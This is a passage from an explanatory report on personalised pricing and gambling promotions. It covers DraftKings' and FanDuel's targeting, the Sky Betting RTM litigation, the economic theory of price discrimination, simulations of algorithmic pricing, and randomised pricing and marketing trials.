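But uplift targeting doesn't always find the people in the worst trouble. Y, who loses $200 a week whatever the company does, may be in far more trouble than X, but an uplift model wouldn't target him, while a VIP programme would offer him rewards. A company that runs its own trials could compare uplift between customers with and without signs of harm to find out whether people with gambling problems respond more strongly to bonuses. It could also exclude customers with such signs before it sends any promotions. To do that, it would need a *risk-detection model*, which flags customers whose activity suggests harm, and would have to be willing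 to give up the revenue.

### DraftKings' elasticity score and the cancelled presentation

The *New York Times* published an inside account of one such system on September 19, 2026. DraftKings built the model in 2023 for its online casino, which offers games such as blackjack and digital slots. According to Defector, those games bring in a third of the company's revenue, although it can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it operates.

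Data scientists trained the model on historical data, and Jayden Butts, then a data analyst at DraftKings, tested it on real customers. Each week it used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity". The company classed customers with below-average scores as "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives. If a few customers respond far more strongly than the rest, they raise the average, so most customers fall below it and the bonuses go to a minority. Butts told the *Times* that the aim was to find out whether a customer would "give us more than we're giving them" and, if so, to "open the floodgates".

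Summaries of the investigation differ on what the score measured. Landes, in *DraftKings Allegedly Used AI to Target Bonus Bets*, describes predicted losses, which would rank customer Y higher. Tupikova (2026), in *NYT*, describes how much players would lose per promotion, which would rank X higher. The name "elasticity" fits Tupikova's version better. Butts's question, taken literally, fits both, since Y also gives the company much more than $10. The difference matters because DraftKings trained the model on historical data, which can make heavy gamblers look responsive to promotions when they have only been getting more offers.

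Two other former employees told the *Times* that they had warned this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and that the company decided not to add any protections.

A separate team at DraftKings was using customer data to predict which users might develop a gambling problem. Jake Shannin, a team member, said that even simple rules did better than guessing at predicting which customers the company would later need to step in and help. In early 2025 the team was ready to present its model to company officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, but the company cancelled the meeting on the day. Two former employees said the company also shelved two other attempts to build similar models.

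Kalani did not deny either story. She told the *Times* the promotion tools are no different from the ones other companies use to find and keep customers. She also said the company's leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling, because "it wasn't evidence-based" and the existing system was a "better methodology".

Her comparison with other companies is fair as a description of the statistics, but there is some reason to treat the two kinds of prediction differently. A company can check a bonus model within days by looking at whether people bet more. A model of gambling harm is much harder to check because the account doesn't show whether the customer is in debt or lying to his family. "Better than guessing" is also a low standard, and account records from other operators are the best guide to how far such models exceed it.

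Even so, it isn't obvious why the company needed stronger evidence to leave a customer alone than to send him an offer. Withholding a bonus costs the customer nothing and the company little, so an imperfect warning could still have been enough to justify it. Sweden, Denmark and the UK already require operators to detect signs of harm and act on them, according to ACMA, so regulators there evidently think detection is good enough to be worth doing. In 2024, discussing whether AI could make betting more addictive, DraftKings' chief executive Jason Robins said, "There is some onus on the individual" (Burleigh, 2024, *DraftKings CEO rebuffs argument that AI could make sports betting more addictive*).

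The evidence for the tools' existence and purpose is strong, because Butts and Shannin spoke under their own names about work they had done, and Kalani confirmed the decision not to predict problem gambling. The evidence on scale is much weaker. Former staff can't say how many people got bonuses because of the score, or how many of those had a gambling problem. DraftKings could, but it withheld its loss and revenue figures when it told members of Congress that it does not target likely losers. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* reports a proposed class action that disputes this denial. The denial also depends on what "likely losers" means. Every casino game has a house edge, so anyone who plays for long enough is likely to lose, and a model can favour people who will play more without having a field labelled "loser".

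### FanDuel and the customers who took a break

The day after the *Times* published its story, Rosenwasser and Axelrod (2026) reported in *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans* that a former employee of FanDuel, DraftKings' main rival, had told CBS News that the company used customer data to find people who were taking a break from gambling and draw them back. This is a use of the churn model, and the people it finds will include some like Z. He also said that FanDuel did not cut off problem gamblers. He recalled colleagues admitting that they knew what they should do, but "we don't want to slow them down from placing a bet".

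Joe Maloney, the president of the Sports Betting Alliance, replied that problem gamblers are few and that FanDuel gives customers tools to limit their bets and deposits. But customers have to turn these tools on themselves, and those who have lost control are less likely to do so, while the offers arrive without their asking.

One of the customers in the CBS report said he bet up to $120,000 a year on a salary of $97,000. FanDuel then suspended him, according to *FanDuel Suspends a Customer* (Tupikova, 2026). The expected loss on $120,000 of bets is $6,000 at a 5% edge and $22,800 at the 19% edge of a four-part combination, which is almost a quarter of his salary before tax. FanDuel already had a record of his bets. The broadcast added his income and his own account of the habit, which he compared to crack cocaine in the 1980s.

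All these claims come from one former employee and one customer, neither of whom can show how FanDuel chose its targets. But there is documentary evidence that a sister company did something very similar. FanDuel belongs to Flutter, an Irish-founded gambling group that also owns Sportsbet and, since 2020, the British company Sky Betting & Gaming.

### What Sky Betting held on one customer

The Sky Betting evidence comes from records that a customer obtained about himself. The courts call him RTM to protect his identity, and he describes himself as a recovering online gambling addict. After losing £46,000, he requested the data the company held on him, and he obtained more in the lawsuit that followed. The records filled over 2,400 spreadsheets. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that the company and its partners had collected hundreds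 of thousands of pieces of data and used them to predict his behaviour and select him for marketing campaigns.

The documents labelled him a "high-value" customer and, when he stopped using the site, one the company wanted to "win back". In 2017 and 2018 it sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails, almost two a day, with free bets and special prizes, and he often deposited money as a direct result. Sky Betting's measures to stop marketing to high-risk customers did not take effect in his case, even though he was spending all his wages.

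RTM sued the two companies behind Sky Betting, Bonne Terre and Hestview, for breaching data protection law. Time limits restricted the claim to the period from 2017 to around the end of 2018, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). The main legal question was whether he had consented to the marketing, and on January 23, 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that he had not. She looked at his actual state of mind and found that he had not been deciding "on a fully autonomous basis", whatever boxes he had ticked. She held that Sky Betting's use of cookies and its marketing emails were unlawful, and so was the profiling, because it served the marketing.

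The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on April 21, 2026, in *RTM -v- Bonne Terre Limited and another*, on all five grounds Sky Betting raised. PPC Land's *UK Court of Appeal rewrites consent rules for gambling marketing* gives a detailed account of the reasoning. The judges held that courts should assess consent objectively, by whether a person's conduct signified informed, specific and freely given agreement, and not by his state of mind. They concluded that RTM had most likely opted in by ticking a box on July 26, 2017, and that neither his addiction nor anything Sky Betting knew about it was relevant to consent. They also found that the trial judge had devised her own test without giving the company a fair chance to respond to it.

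The argument for an objective test is that a company emailing millions of people can't check each person's state of mind. The Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, proposed a compromise under which consent might be invalid if the company knew the customer was vulnerable. The judges also rejected this, because courts would have to decide both whether someone had a condition that impaired his consent and whether the company knew, and companies would have to prove that they didn't know. But unlike an ordinary sender of emails, Sky Betting had thousands of spreadsheets about RTM and had used them to predict what he would do.

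The appeal court found that Sky Betting built its customer profiles mainly from transactions. It used cookies, which track people's browsing, to personalise adverts on social media and other websites. The trial judge had mistakenly thought that cookies were used for the personalised emails. A betting company can therefore target customers using their bets and deposits, without tracking them around the web.

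The appeal judges sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM can still argue that the company used his data unfairly, even if he consented. They accepted that marketing to someone might be unfair if the company knew that his will was compromised. Sky Betting had also accepted at trial that a gambling company can't claim a "legitimate interest", a legal alternative to consent, in marketing to a known problem gambler. Both points depend on what the company knows, so a company that wants to keep sending offers has a reason not to find out whether a customer has a gambling problem. On September 28, 2026, the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on some of his grounds, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). He has asked, among other things, whether consent has a subjective element after all.

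Although the ruling was overturned, the documents are still among the best evidence of what a betting company records about one person and how it uses that information. It is less clear how typical the company's practices were. Will Prochaska of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads called them "indicative of how the sector operates". The barristers at 5 Essex Chambers thought the profiling exceptionally sophisticated and cautioned against applying the High Court ruling to companies in general. Flutter says it has made significant changes since the period in question.

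The documents also can't show how much of the £46,000 RTM would have lost without the emails. Estimating that would require comparing him with similar customers who got fewer emails, using data that Sky Betting has and RTM doesn't. The High Court put off the question of compensation, so no judge has decided this.

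## Economic theory: when tailored prices and offers leave people worse off

A company that tailors its prices expects to earn more, but its customers don't necessarily lose. The extra money may come from selling to people who could not afford the old price, or from charging more to people who were already buying. Economists can predict which will happen if they know enough about the seller, its rivals and how well customers judge their own interests.

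### One seller and well-informed buyers

The worst case for buyers is first-degree or *perfect* price discrimination, in which a single seller charges each person exactly the most they would pay, as in the hotel example. The economist Arthur Pigou analysed this case in 1920. Every worthwhile sale happens, but the buyers are no better off than if the product did not exist.

Real sellers usually know only roughly what kind of buyer they are dealing with. Pigou also studied a seller who can tell two groups apart, and found that if both groups would buy at the single price, and each group's demand falls in a straight line, separate prices leave total sales unchanged and lower the total surplus, as happened with Buyers A and B earlier. Later economists looked for kinds of demand that reverse this result. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) instead worked out what could happen under every possible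 way of dividing buyers into groups, in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*.

A small example shows how their method works. Suppose 18 people each want one unit of a product that costs nothing to make. Six would pay up to $1, six up to $2 and six up to $3. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it charges $2, which brings in $24 from 12 buyers, while $1 or $3 would bring in only $18. The six people who would pay $3 each pay $1 less than they were willing to, and the six who would pay only $1 don't buy.

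Now suppose someone divides the 18 people into two groups and tells the seller who is in which. The first group has all six of the $1 people, two of the $2 people and four of the $3 people. In this group, prices of $1, $2 and $3 all bring in $12, so the seller has no reason to charge more than $1. The second group has the other four $2 people and the other two $3 people, and its most profitable price is $2, which also brings in $12. Everyone now buys. The seller still makes $24, or 4/3 per person, but consumer surplus has doubled from $6 to $12, or from 1/3 to 2/3 per person.

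A different division does the opposite. The seller could just as well charge $3 in the first group, since it makes $12 either way. Suppose the second group is split again, with one $2 person joining the two $3 people. A price of $2 or $3 brings in $6 from this new group, so the seller may charge $3. The seller charges the last three people $2, the most each will pay. It makes $24 again, but only nine people buy, and none of them keeps any surplus.

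| How the seller prices | People who buy | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $2 | 12 | $24 | $6 |
| Each person's exact limit | 18 | $36 | $0 |
| The division that is best for buyers | 18 | $24 | $12 |
| The division that is worst for buyers | 9 | $24 | $0 |

Bergemann and colleagues proved that the last three rows are the corners of the range of possible outcomes. Dividing the buyers into the right groups can produce any combination of profit and consumer surplus, as long as consumer surplus isn't negative, the seller makes at least its single-price profit, and the two together don't exceed the product's total value to all buyers ($36 here). Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found counterexamples to their side claim that one group per price is always enough, but the main result stands.

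Dividing customers into groups can therefore leave them better or worse off. The division that helps buyers works only because the seller would earn exactly as much by charging $1 as by charging more, and a seller that could identify everyone's limit would rather have $36. The division also treats identical people differently, since four of the $3 people pay $1 and two pay $2. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company with a lot of data might create such groups for its users' benefit, perhaps under pressure from regulators. They add that a company selling the data would want to sell as much of it as possible, which pushes towards the $36 outcome. A retailer that uses its own data also has an incentive to reach that outcome.

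### Competition

Competition changes the result because a rival can undercut a price that is too high. The standard example comes from a 1988 paper by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives. Imagine two tyre shops at opposite ends of a ten-mile road, with customers spread evenly along it. The tyres are identical, and each mile of driving costs a customer $1 in time and petrol. If each shop has to charge everyone the same price, both end up charging $10 above cost. A shop that cut its price by $1 would win only the customers in the next half mile, and the profit from them would be about what the shop lost by charging its existing customers $1 less.

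Now suppose both shops can see where each customer lives. One customer lives two miles from the left shop and eight miles from the right one. The right shop will cut its price to cost to win her. She saves $6 of driving by staying with the left shop, so it can charge her up to $6 above cost. Someone who lives next door to a shop still pays $10 above cost, and everyone else pays less than before. The average markup falls to $5, so the shops' profits halve.

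This result depends partly on customers living evenly along the road. If most live near the middle, the shops already compete hard for them with a single price. Suppose the number of customers falls steadily from the middle to zero at each end. Then the single price is $5 above cost, while the personal prices are the same as before. With personal prices, the quarter of customers who live within two and a half miles of a shop pay more than the single price, although the average personal price is only about $3.33 above cost.

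Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, extended this analysis to any number of sellers and many patterns of demand. They found that personalised pricing helps buyers who see two products as close substitutes and hurts those who strongly prefer one. These gains and losses don't always follow wealth. A wealthy person who would pay a lot for either product gets a good price because both sellers compete for her. Under a fairly mild condition on how preferences are spread, buyers gain as a group if all of them would buy something even when each seller charges everyone the same price.

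When the single price is too high for some people, the result can reverse. Personalised pricing brings in many of these people, but it also lets sellers take more from everyone who has no good alternative. Someone who values only one of the products at more than its cost faces a monopolist even in a market with several sellers. In Rhodes and Zhou's simulations with two sellers, buyers as a group lose once the share of people who don't buy at the single price passes a threshold of 18% to 29%, depending on how valuations are spread. Sellers start to gain at a lower threshold of 11% to 18%, and between the two thresholds both sides benefit.

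CCIA, the technology trade body, cites this research in defence of personalised grocery prices, arguing that nearly everyone buys groceries. The argument has some force if shoppers choose a store for their whole weekly shop, but less if the store personalises each item's price after they arrive, because a shopper may skip the cereal rather than drive elsewhere for it. The theory also assumes that shoppers see every seller's offer and all sellers have the data. Rhodes and Zhou found that when only some sellers can personalise, buyers can do worse than when all or none can. A national chain competing with a corner shop looks more like that case.

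Tekdir (2026), in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, studied two sellers that compete for some customers and each have others who are captive, meaning they never look elsewhere. For any given level of industry profit, consumers are worst off when the sellers can tell perfectly who is captive. Years of purchases on a loyalty card seem likely to be good evidence of who is captive.

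In principle, buyers could protect themselves by choosing who sees their data. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) describes an outcome in which customers with weak preferences reveal them to every seller, while those with a strong favourite reveal them to every seller except the favourite. On the tyre road, someone living next to the left shop would tell only the right shop her address. The right shop would make her a very good offer, and the left shop would have to compete with it without knowing that she lives next door. Every customer then does better than with a single price. In practice, though, a person's favourite shop is usually the one that already has her records.

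### What a non-discrimination rule does in theory

A law meant to make a seller treat two groups alike, such as men and women, may achieve little if it only bans the seller from using gender directly, since other data can stand in for it. Strack and Yang's *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) analyses a stricter rule, under which both groups must face the same distribution of prices among people who cost the same to serve. The paper assumes that the seller has no rivals and knows the most each customer would pay.

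They showed that the seller's best response is to pair people from the two groups and charge each pair one price. Suppose the first group has two people, who would pay $10 and $30, and the second has two who would pay $36 and $50. The product costs nothing to make. Without the rule, the seller charges each person the most they would pay and makes $126. With it, the seller does best by pairing the $10 person with the $50 person and charging both $50, and pairing the $30 person with the $36 person and charging both $30. Each group now faces one price of $50 and one of $30, and the seller makes $110.

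Only the person who would pay $36 gains, keeping $6 of surplus. The $10 person no longer buys. He loses no surplus, because he had none at a price of $10, but a legislator who wanted to help the poorer group would probably be disappointed. In Strack and Yang's general result, both groups can gain, but the group the law is meant to protect may gain less. If the rule covers the prices people pay as well as the prices they see, it helps the group willing to pay more and hurts the group willing to pay less.

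Another possible rule would keep all prices within a set band. Munagala, Shen and Xu (2024), in *The Limits of Interval-Regulated Price Discrimination*, found that if buyers can be divided so that the seller's own best prices fall inside the band, at least one such division gives all the extra surplus to buyers. Like Bergemann and colleagues' result, this proves that a division favouring buyers exists but gives a seller no reason to choose it.

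### When buyers misjudge what they are buying

Everything so far assumes that a person who pays $20 for something gets at least $20 worth of benefit. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) drops this assumption. Its example is a bank that charges a fee for keeping an account and another for each dollar a customer overdraws. Some customers overdraw by $2 more than others.

If these customers overdraw more because they find it convenient, identifying them does not reduce total welfare, though they lose some surplus to the bank. The bank charges them a high account fee, which they are willing to pay, and can stop charging for overdrafts, so nobody skips a useful overdraft to avoid a charge.

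Suppose some of a bank's customers overdraw more than they expect to, for instance because they misjudge when a bill will leave the account. They won't pay a higher account fee for overdrafts they don't expect, so the bank can make money from the mistake only through the overdraft fee. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's example, the most profitable fee per dollar overdrawn is $2 times the share of customers who make the mistake. If that share is a quarter and the bank cannot tell who makes the mistake, the fee is 50 cents and the mistake costs each of them $1. If the bank can identify them, it raises their fee to $2 and the mistake costs each of them $4. The careful customers are no better off, since the bank takes their whole surplus in either case.

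Competition doesn't bring overdraft fees down, because customers who don't expect to overdraw won't switch banks for a lower one. Banks compete by lowering the account fee instead, which benefits careful customers, who avoid the overdraft charges. If banks can tell the two groups apart, careful customers lose this subsidy and careless ones pay more. Under perfect competition, both groups end up worse off and the banks make no extra profit. If customers had ordinary preferences, the data would make no difference under perfect competition.

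Heidhues and Kőszegi also found cases in which identifying naive customers does not reduce total welfare. If careful phone users cut short useful calls to avoid a charge for extra minutes, a phone company that knows who is careful can drop the charge for them. Naive users pay the charge and lose money, but total welfare is unchanged because the money only moves from them to the company.

Oren Bar-Gill, a law professor, has applied a similar distinction to prices themselves. A person's willingness to pay reflects both a product's value to them and any mistaken beliefs they have about it, and an algorithm that learns from purchases will pick up both. Suppose a gadget costs $30 to make and is worth $25 to a buyer who thinks it is worth $40. If the seller charges $40, the buyer loses $15 and the seller gains $10. A better-informed customer would not have bought the gadget at that price, and the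 sale leaves the buyer and seller $5 worse off in total.

Data can also help a company choose which product to show. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) modelled a platform that offers a user one product at a time, at a price. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that for a while the user gets no sign that they are bad. The platform learns from similar users which products are glossy, and the user doesn't realise that it knows. It can then steer her towards good products, but also towards glossy bad ones that she will go on buying. If the gloss wears off quickly, the help in finding good products outweighs the harm and she gains, but if it lasts, she loses and the platform profits. In that case, a bigger catalogue leaves her even worse off, because there are more glossy products to choose from.

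### Applying this to gambling

An earlier version of Heidhues and Kőszegi's paper (2014), *Using Information about Naivete to Price Discriminate*, lists gambling among the markets that their model covers. The house edge corresponds to the overdraft fee, and the bonus corresponds to the cheap account. Customers who underestimate the edge will not switch to a company with a lower one, so companies have more reason to compete on bonuses. Careful bettors can profit from the bonuses, at least until the company identifies them and limits their accounts.

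Bets also look better than they are for a long time. Someone who buys a $20 four-part combination ticket with a 19% bookmaker's edge loses $3.80 on average, but wins about one time in 16. They would need to buy more than 1,000 tickets, which takes about 20 years at one a week, before their losses were clearly larger than bad luck could explain.

Suppose three people each buy one of these tickets after getting an email from the company. The first would gladly pay $5 for the pleasure of dreaming about the win, so he comes out $1.20 ahead on average. The second would pay $1 for the fun and thinks the odds are fair, so he loses $2.80 on average. The third, like Customer Z in the previous section, was trying to stop gambling and bought the ticket because the email set off a craving. An uplift model based only on their bets will give all three the same score. Acemoglu and colleagues cite separate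 work by Liu and co-authors, in which sharing data helps consumers find things they like but also lets companies identify people who struggle with temptation.

In theory, then, a strong response to a bonus is poor evidence that the customer benefits. This argument doesn't establish how many customers are like the second or third person. If nearly all of them are like the first, targeting the people who respond most is harmless, and may even give bonuses to those who enjoy them most.

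### Are losses the price of entertainment?

Some economists would go further than the industry's claim that losses buy entertainment. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that even addiction can be the choice of someone who foresees its harms and accepts them. On this view, a bonus can't hurt anyone, because customers can ignore it and will use it only if they expect to be better off.

Customer X from the previous section ended the week $25 poorer because of a $10 bonus. If the argument is right, the extra betting gave him at least $25 worth of enjoyment. That is possible, since people often spend $25 on an evening out, but only if X had a fair idea of what the extra betting would cost and was glad, on reflection, to do it.

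This theory does not easily explain why people ask a betting company to block them, since someone who fully controls his gambling could just stop. Nor does it easily explain why people set a deposit limit and then try to get round it. Their behaviour makes sense if they want one thing when they set the block or limit and another when the urge comes, but then it is unclear which choice should count as their preference. An offer can hurt such a person even if he resists it, because resisting is unpleasant.

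The entertainment argument can also be true of most customers and still fail for a company's customers as a whole. In an invented example, 95 customers each lose $200 a year and get $300 worth of fun, while five each lose $10,000 and get $2,000 worth. The 95 have a combined net gain of $9,500, and the five have a combined net loss of $40,000. The five also provide 72% of the company's revenue. In a survey, 95% of customers would say they are happy with what they spend, but an algorithm designed to raise revenue would concentrate on the other 5%.

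Large losses alone don't prove that someone is being exploited. A rich person may choose to spend $10,000 a year on gambling, as others do on sailing. This comparison fails only where customers are mistaken about the cost or can't control their betting, so critics who treat every heavy loser as a victim are assuming one of these conditions without showing it.

### Software that sets prices and software that shops

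Competition protects buyers only if sellers undercut each other. Economists worry that pricing algorithms may learn not to, which is known as *algorithmic collusion*. Earlier simulations had two sellers set prices using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each price by trial and error. The sellers sometimes kept prices above the competitive level without being instructed to cooperate, though later work found that this depended heavily on the settings.

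Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one gets every sale. Of the 21 pairings of standard algorithms that did not include one called UCB, 20 ended up with prices near cost after 10 million rounds. But when both sellers used UCB, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

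Language models kept prices high when they were given the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price each round. Their prices moved towards cost when they were given a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing plan only occasionally. A model may pass up a profitable price cut because the rival could respond with lower prices later. These are simulations with two sellers, so they are weak evidence about a real supermarket. They are still relevant to the tyre shops, whose customers gained from personalised pricing only because each shop was ready to go down to cost for the other's customers.

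Buyers can use software too. An AI agent that checks every shop could make sellers compete for a captive customer, although it may also reveal how much she is willing to pay. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, found another problem with AI assistants that recommend two products and leave the choice to the shopper. Suppose a shopper used to choose between an excellent product and a poor one, and bought the excellent one. An assistant now shows her the excellent product beside a decent, cheaper one. The price difference catches her attention and she buys the decent one, even though the quality she gives up is worth more to her than the money she saves. This can happen even when the assistant correctly ranks the excellent product first and that product's price has fallen. An agent that picks the product itself avoids this mistake, but because it gives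 full weight to differences in quality, sellers may respond by raising their prices.

Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) found in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* that AI generally helps buyers when it makes each seller easier to check, but can hurt them when it lets them check more details before they buy. A buyer who has found a seller that fits her needs exactly has less reason to consider another, so sellers can charge more.

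### Which assumptions can be measured

For ordinary goods, most of the assumptions that decide the outcome can be checked against company records. A retailer can count how many people leave without buying, which is roughly the share that Rhodes and Zhou's result depends on. A regulator can find out which sellers hold data on the same customers. What people would have paid is harder to measure, but *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) shows that prices and quantities from before and after a change are sometimes enough to tell whether buyers gained.

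Suppose a single seller with no production costs used to sell 100 units at $10 each. It now sells 90 units at $8 to one group and 30 at $12 to another. Before the change, it could have charged everyone $8 but chose not to. At most 125 people can have been willing to buy at that price, because with more buyers it would have made more than the $1,000 it earned at $10. Ninety of those people are in the $8 group, which leaves at most 35 in the $12 group. So at least 65 of the original 100 buyers must be in the $8 group, saving $2 each, or at least $130 in total. The original buyers in the $12 group lose at most $2 each, or at most $70 in total. Buyers as a group therefore gain at least $60.

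If the seller had instead sold 50 units at $8 and 52 at $12, buyers would certainly have lost overall, even though total sales rose. The 52 buyers paying $12 would lose $2 each, or $104 in total, while the other 50 would gain at most $2 each, or $100 in total. In many other cases, the prices and quantities are not enough to tell whether buyers gained or lost. The method also assumes that the seller has no competitors, that customers' tastes have not changed in the meantime, and that people are right about what they are buying.

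That last assumption matters most in gambling, and sales figures can't test it, but experiments could. A betting company could show a random half of its customers how much they should expect to lose. If those customers then bet much less than the others, many had misunderstood the price. The company could also ask customers, on a day when they are not betting, whether they want any bonuses next month. Someone who understands the offers and controls his gambling has little reason to turn down free bets, so if many refused, that would suggest they don't trust themselves with the bonuses. Some would refuse only because they dislike marketing emails, so the company would have to put the bonuses in customers' accounts without sending any.

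## Randomised trials of prices and gambling promotions

Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that the largest technology firms often run thousands of online experiments at once, and add that platforms test prices, discounts and incentives in the same way. Very few of the results become public, because a company only needs to know which version earned more, and publishing would show rivals what its customers will pay. Most published pricing trials come from academics who worked with a company and needed its permission to publish. A company whose personalised prices failed has little reason to give permission, so the published gains are probably larger than a typical company achieves.

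Random assignment also deals with differences that nobody recorded, such as whether a customer has just been paid. The groups initially differ only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups get bigger. But if people later leave one group for reasons connected with their behaviour, comparing those who remain can mislead as badly as a comparison without randomisation.

### ZipRecruiter's prices

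Dubé and Misra studied ZipRecruiter, a US website where employers advertise jobs. Their trials covered its smallest customers, typically with fewer than 50 employees, which paid $99 a month. Between August 28 and September 29, 2015, 7,867 of these firms reached the page that asked for a credit card, having already answered questions about their business and the job. The site then showed each firm one of ten monthly prices, picked at random, from $19 to $399.

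At $19, 36% of the firms signed up, compared with 24% at $99 and 11% at $399. An extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so nearly all the revenue from each one was profit, and the company was charging far too little to maximise profit. Dubé and Misra estimated that the best single price was $327, which would halve sign-ups but raise revenue per visiting firm by 55%.

They then calculated a price for each firm from its answers. These prices ran from $126 to $6,292, and expected revenue was 19% higher than at $327. ZipRecruiter's managers refused to go above $499, partly because they feared losing goodwill. With that cap, the expected gain over $327 was 8%.

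A second trial tested these predictions on about 5,300 new firms between October 27 and November 17, 2015. A quarter saw a price of $99, a quarter saw $249 and half saw a personal price of up to $499. Average revenue per visiting firm was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. Most of the gain came from raising the price for everyone, which added about $15 per firm. Personalising the price added less than $4 more, and that gain fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 soon after the first trial and kept it there until at least 2021.

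Whether customers gained from personal prices depends on the single price used for comparison.

| Single price | What it was | Firms quoted less under personal pricing | Change in total consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | The price before the trials | None | A loss, as no firm paid less |
| $249 | The price ZipRecruiter adopted | Fewer than half | Down 11% with the $499 cap |
| $327 | The estimated best single price | 63% | Down 25% without the cap, 2% with it |

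The middle figure of "fewer than half" follows from the median personal price, which was $277.

CCIA writes that a randomised trial at a large digital platform showed that more than 60% of individual consumers pay less under personalisation. If it means this trial, the customers were businesses, not individual consumers. They were quoted a lower price, but only about one in seven signed up. The price was lower only in comparison with $327, which ZipRecruiter never charged as its standard price. Dubé and Misra make a case for using $327, arguing that a company that had studied its demand properly would have ended up near it, but ZipRecruiter did study its demand and chose $249.

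Buyers' loss of surplus is also less certain than the gain in revenue. Without the cap, buyers lose about $24 per visiting firm while ZipRecruiter gains less than $8. Much of that loss falls on the few firms with very high personalised prices, and about a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price tested. With the cap, buyers lose about $2 and the company gains about $3, a small combined gain.

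The total also doesn't show who gained. Firms quoted less than $327 tended to be smaller, with around 10 employees compared with 20 for the others. Dubé and Misra recalculated the effect with measures that give more weight to customers who get little surplus. On the measure that gives those customers the most weight, personal pricing without a cap raised consumer welfare by 39% compared with charging every firm $327.

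They also worked out what would happen if a privacy law barred ZipRecruiter from using some of its data. Every combination of data they tested left buyers worse off than a single best price would. In several cases, using less data left buyers even worse off than full personalisation did, which is possible under the theory of price discrimination. A law that bars only some data could therefore hurt the people it is meant to help.

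### Coupons, with and without a rival

ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from competitors. A shop with a rival across the road can't assume that, and a trial run by one shop alone won't measure the rival's response. Suppose a cinema sends a coupon to 1,000 people near its rival and gains 30 customers. If the rival starts sending coupons to people near the first cinema, the first cinema's coupon might bring in only 10, and it will also have to discount tickets for some of its own regulars.

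*Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons* (2017) reports one of the few trials designed to detect this. A large mobile phone company randomly varied the prices of two competing cinemas at the same time by sending coupons to people's phones based on their current and past locations. Discounts raised profits substantially in an off-peak period, and each cinema could gain by sending coupons to people near the other one. But this tactic, which marketers call geoconquesting, was less profitable when both cinemas used it. That fits the theory that competition limits what sellers gain from targeting, at least when they target by location.

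*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) describes a trial with far more participants, run with a large US home-decor retailer. The retailer emails its customers a coupon every day for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off an order. In May and June 2024 it randomly split 20 million customers in half. One half got coupons from its existing system, which grouped people mostly by how much they spent and how long they had been customers. The other half got coupons from a new model that estimated each person's sensitivity to discounts from their recent purchases, website visits and use of email. The retailer gave both systems the same promotional budget.

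Over the 11 days that the retailer reported to the researchers, the new model raised revenue by 4.5% and profit by 5.6%. It sent 12% more of the 12%-off coupons, and revenue from orders using those coupons tripled. Baek and his co-authors take this to mean that the model was sending small discounts to people who would have bought anyway. On a $200 order, such a customer pays $176 with 12% off instead of $170 with 15% off. The bigger discounts went to people who seemed to need them, often bargain hunters who clicked on emails and regularly used coupons.

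The retailer gave the researchers only overall percentages, which did not measure whether customers gained. Both halves received personalised coupons, so the trial also can't show whether shoppers would have done better if everyone had received the same coupon. Eleven days is too short to tell whether the offers created new purchases or brought forward orders people would have placed a few weeks later.

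In a side experiment, 150,000 customers each got a random coupon every day for 11 days. People who had seen only small discounts in the previous five days were 56% to 70% more likely to buy than people who had recently seen a big one, depending on the size of that day's coupon. The effect varied a lot with the number of days counted, and purchases were very rare, so these figures are rough. Baek and colleagues used the pattern to calculate that, in theory, the most profitable schedule is several days of poor coupons, to lower a customer's expectations, and then one good one. If customers remember three days of offers, one possible cycle is a 15% discount for three days, 12% for three days and 20% for one day.

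### Turning off betting messages

The closest equivalent in gambling is a trial that removed direct marketing. For *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) recruited Australians who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and said they were willing to stop getting emails, texts, app notifications and calls from betting companies. The researchers asked a random group to opt out with every company where they had an account, and to send screenshots or emails as proof. The others carried on as usual. In August 2023, both groups filled in a short survey every two days for two weeks.

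| Over 14 days | Kept getting messages (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets placed | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23% fewer |
| Amount staked (Australian dollars) | $185.50 | $113.40 | 39% less |
| Harms reported per survey, out of 10 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67% fewer |

Participants reported harms by answering ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had felt distressed about their betting in the past 48 hours. About half of the participants scored in the moderate-risk or problem range on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard survey measure.

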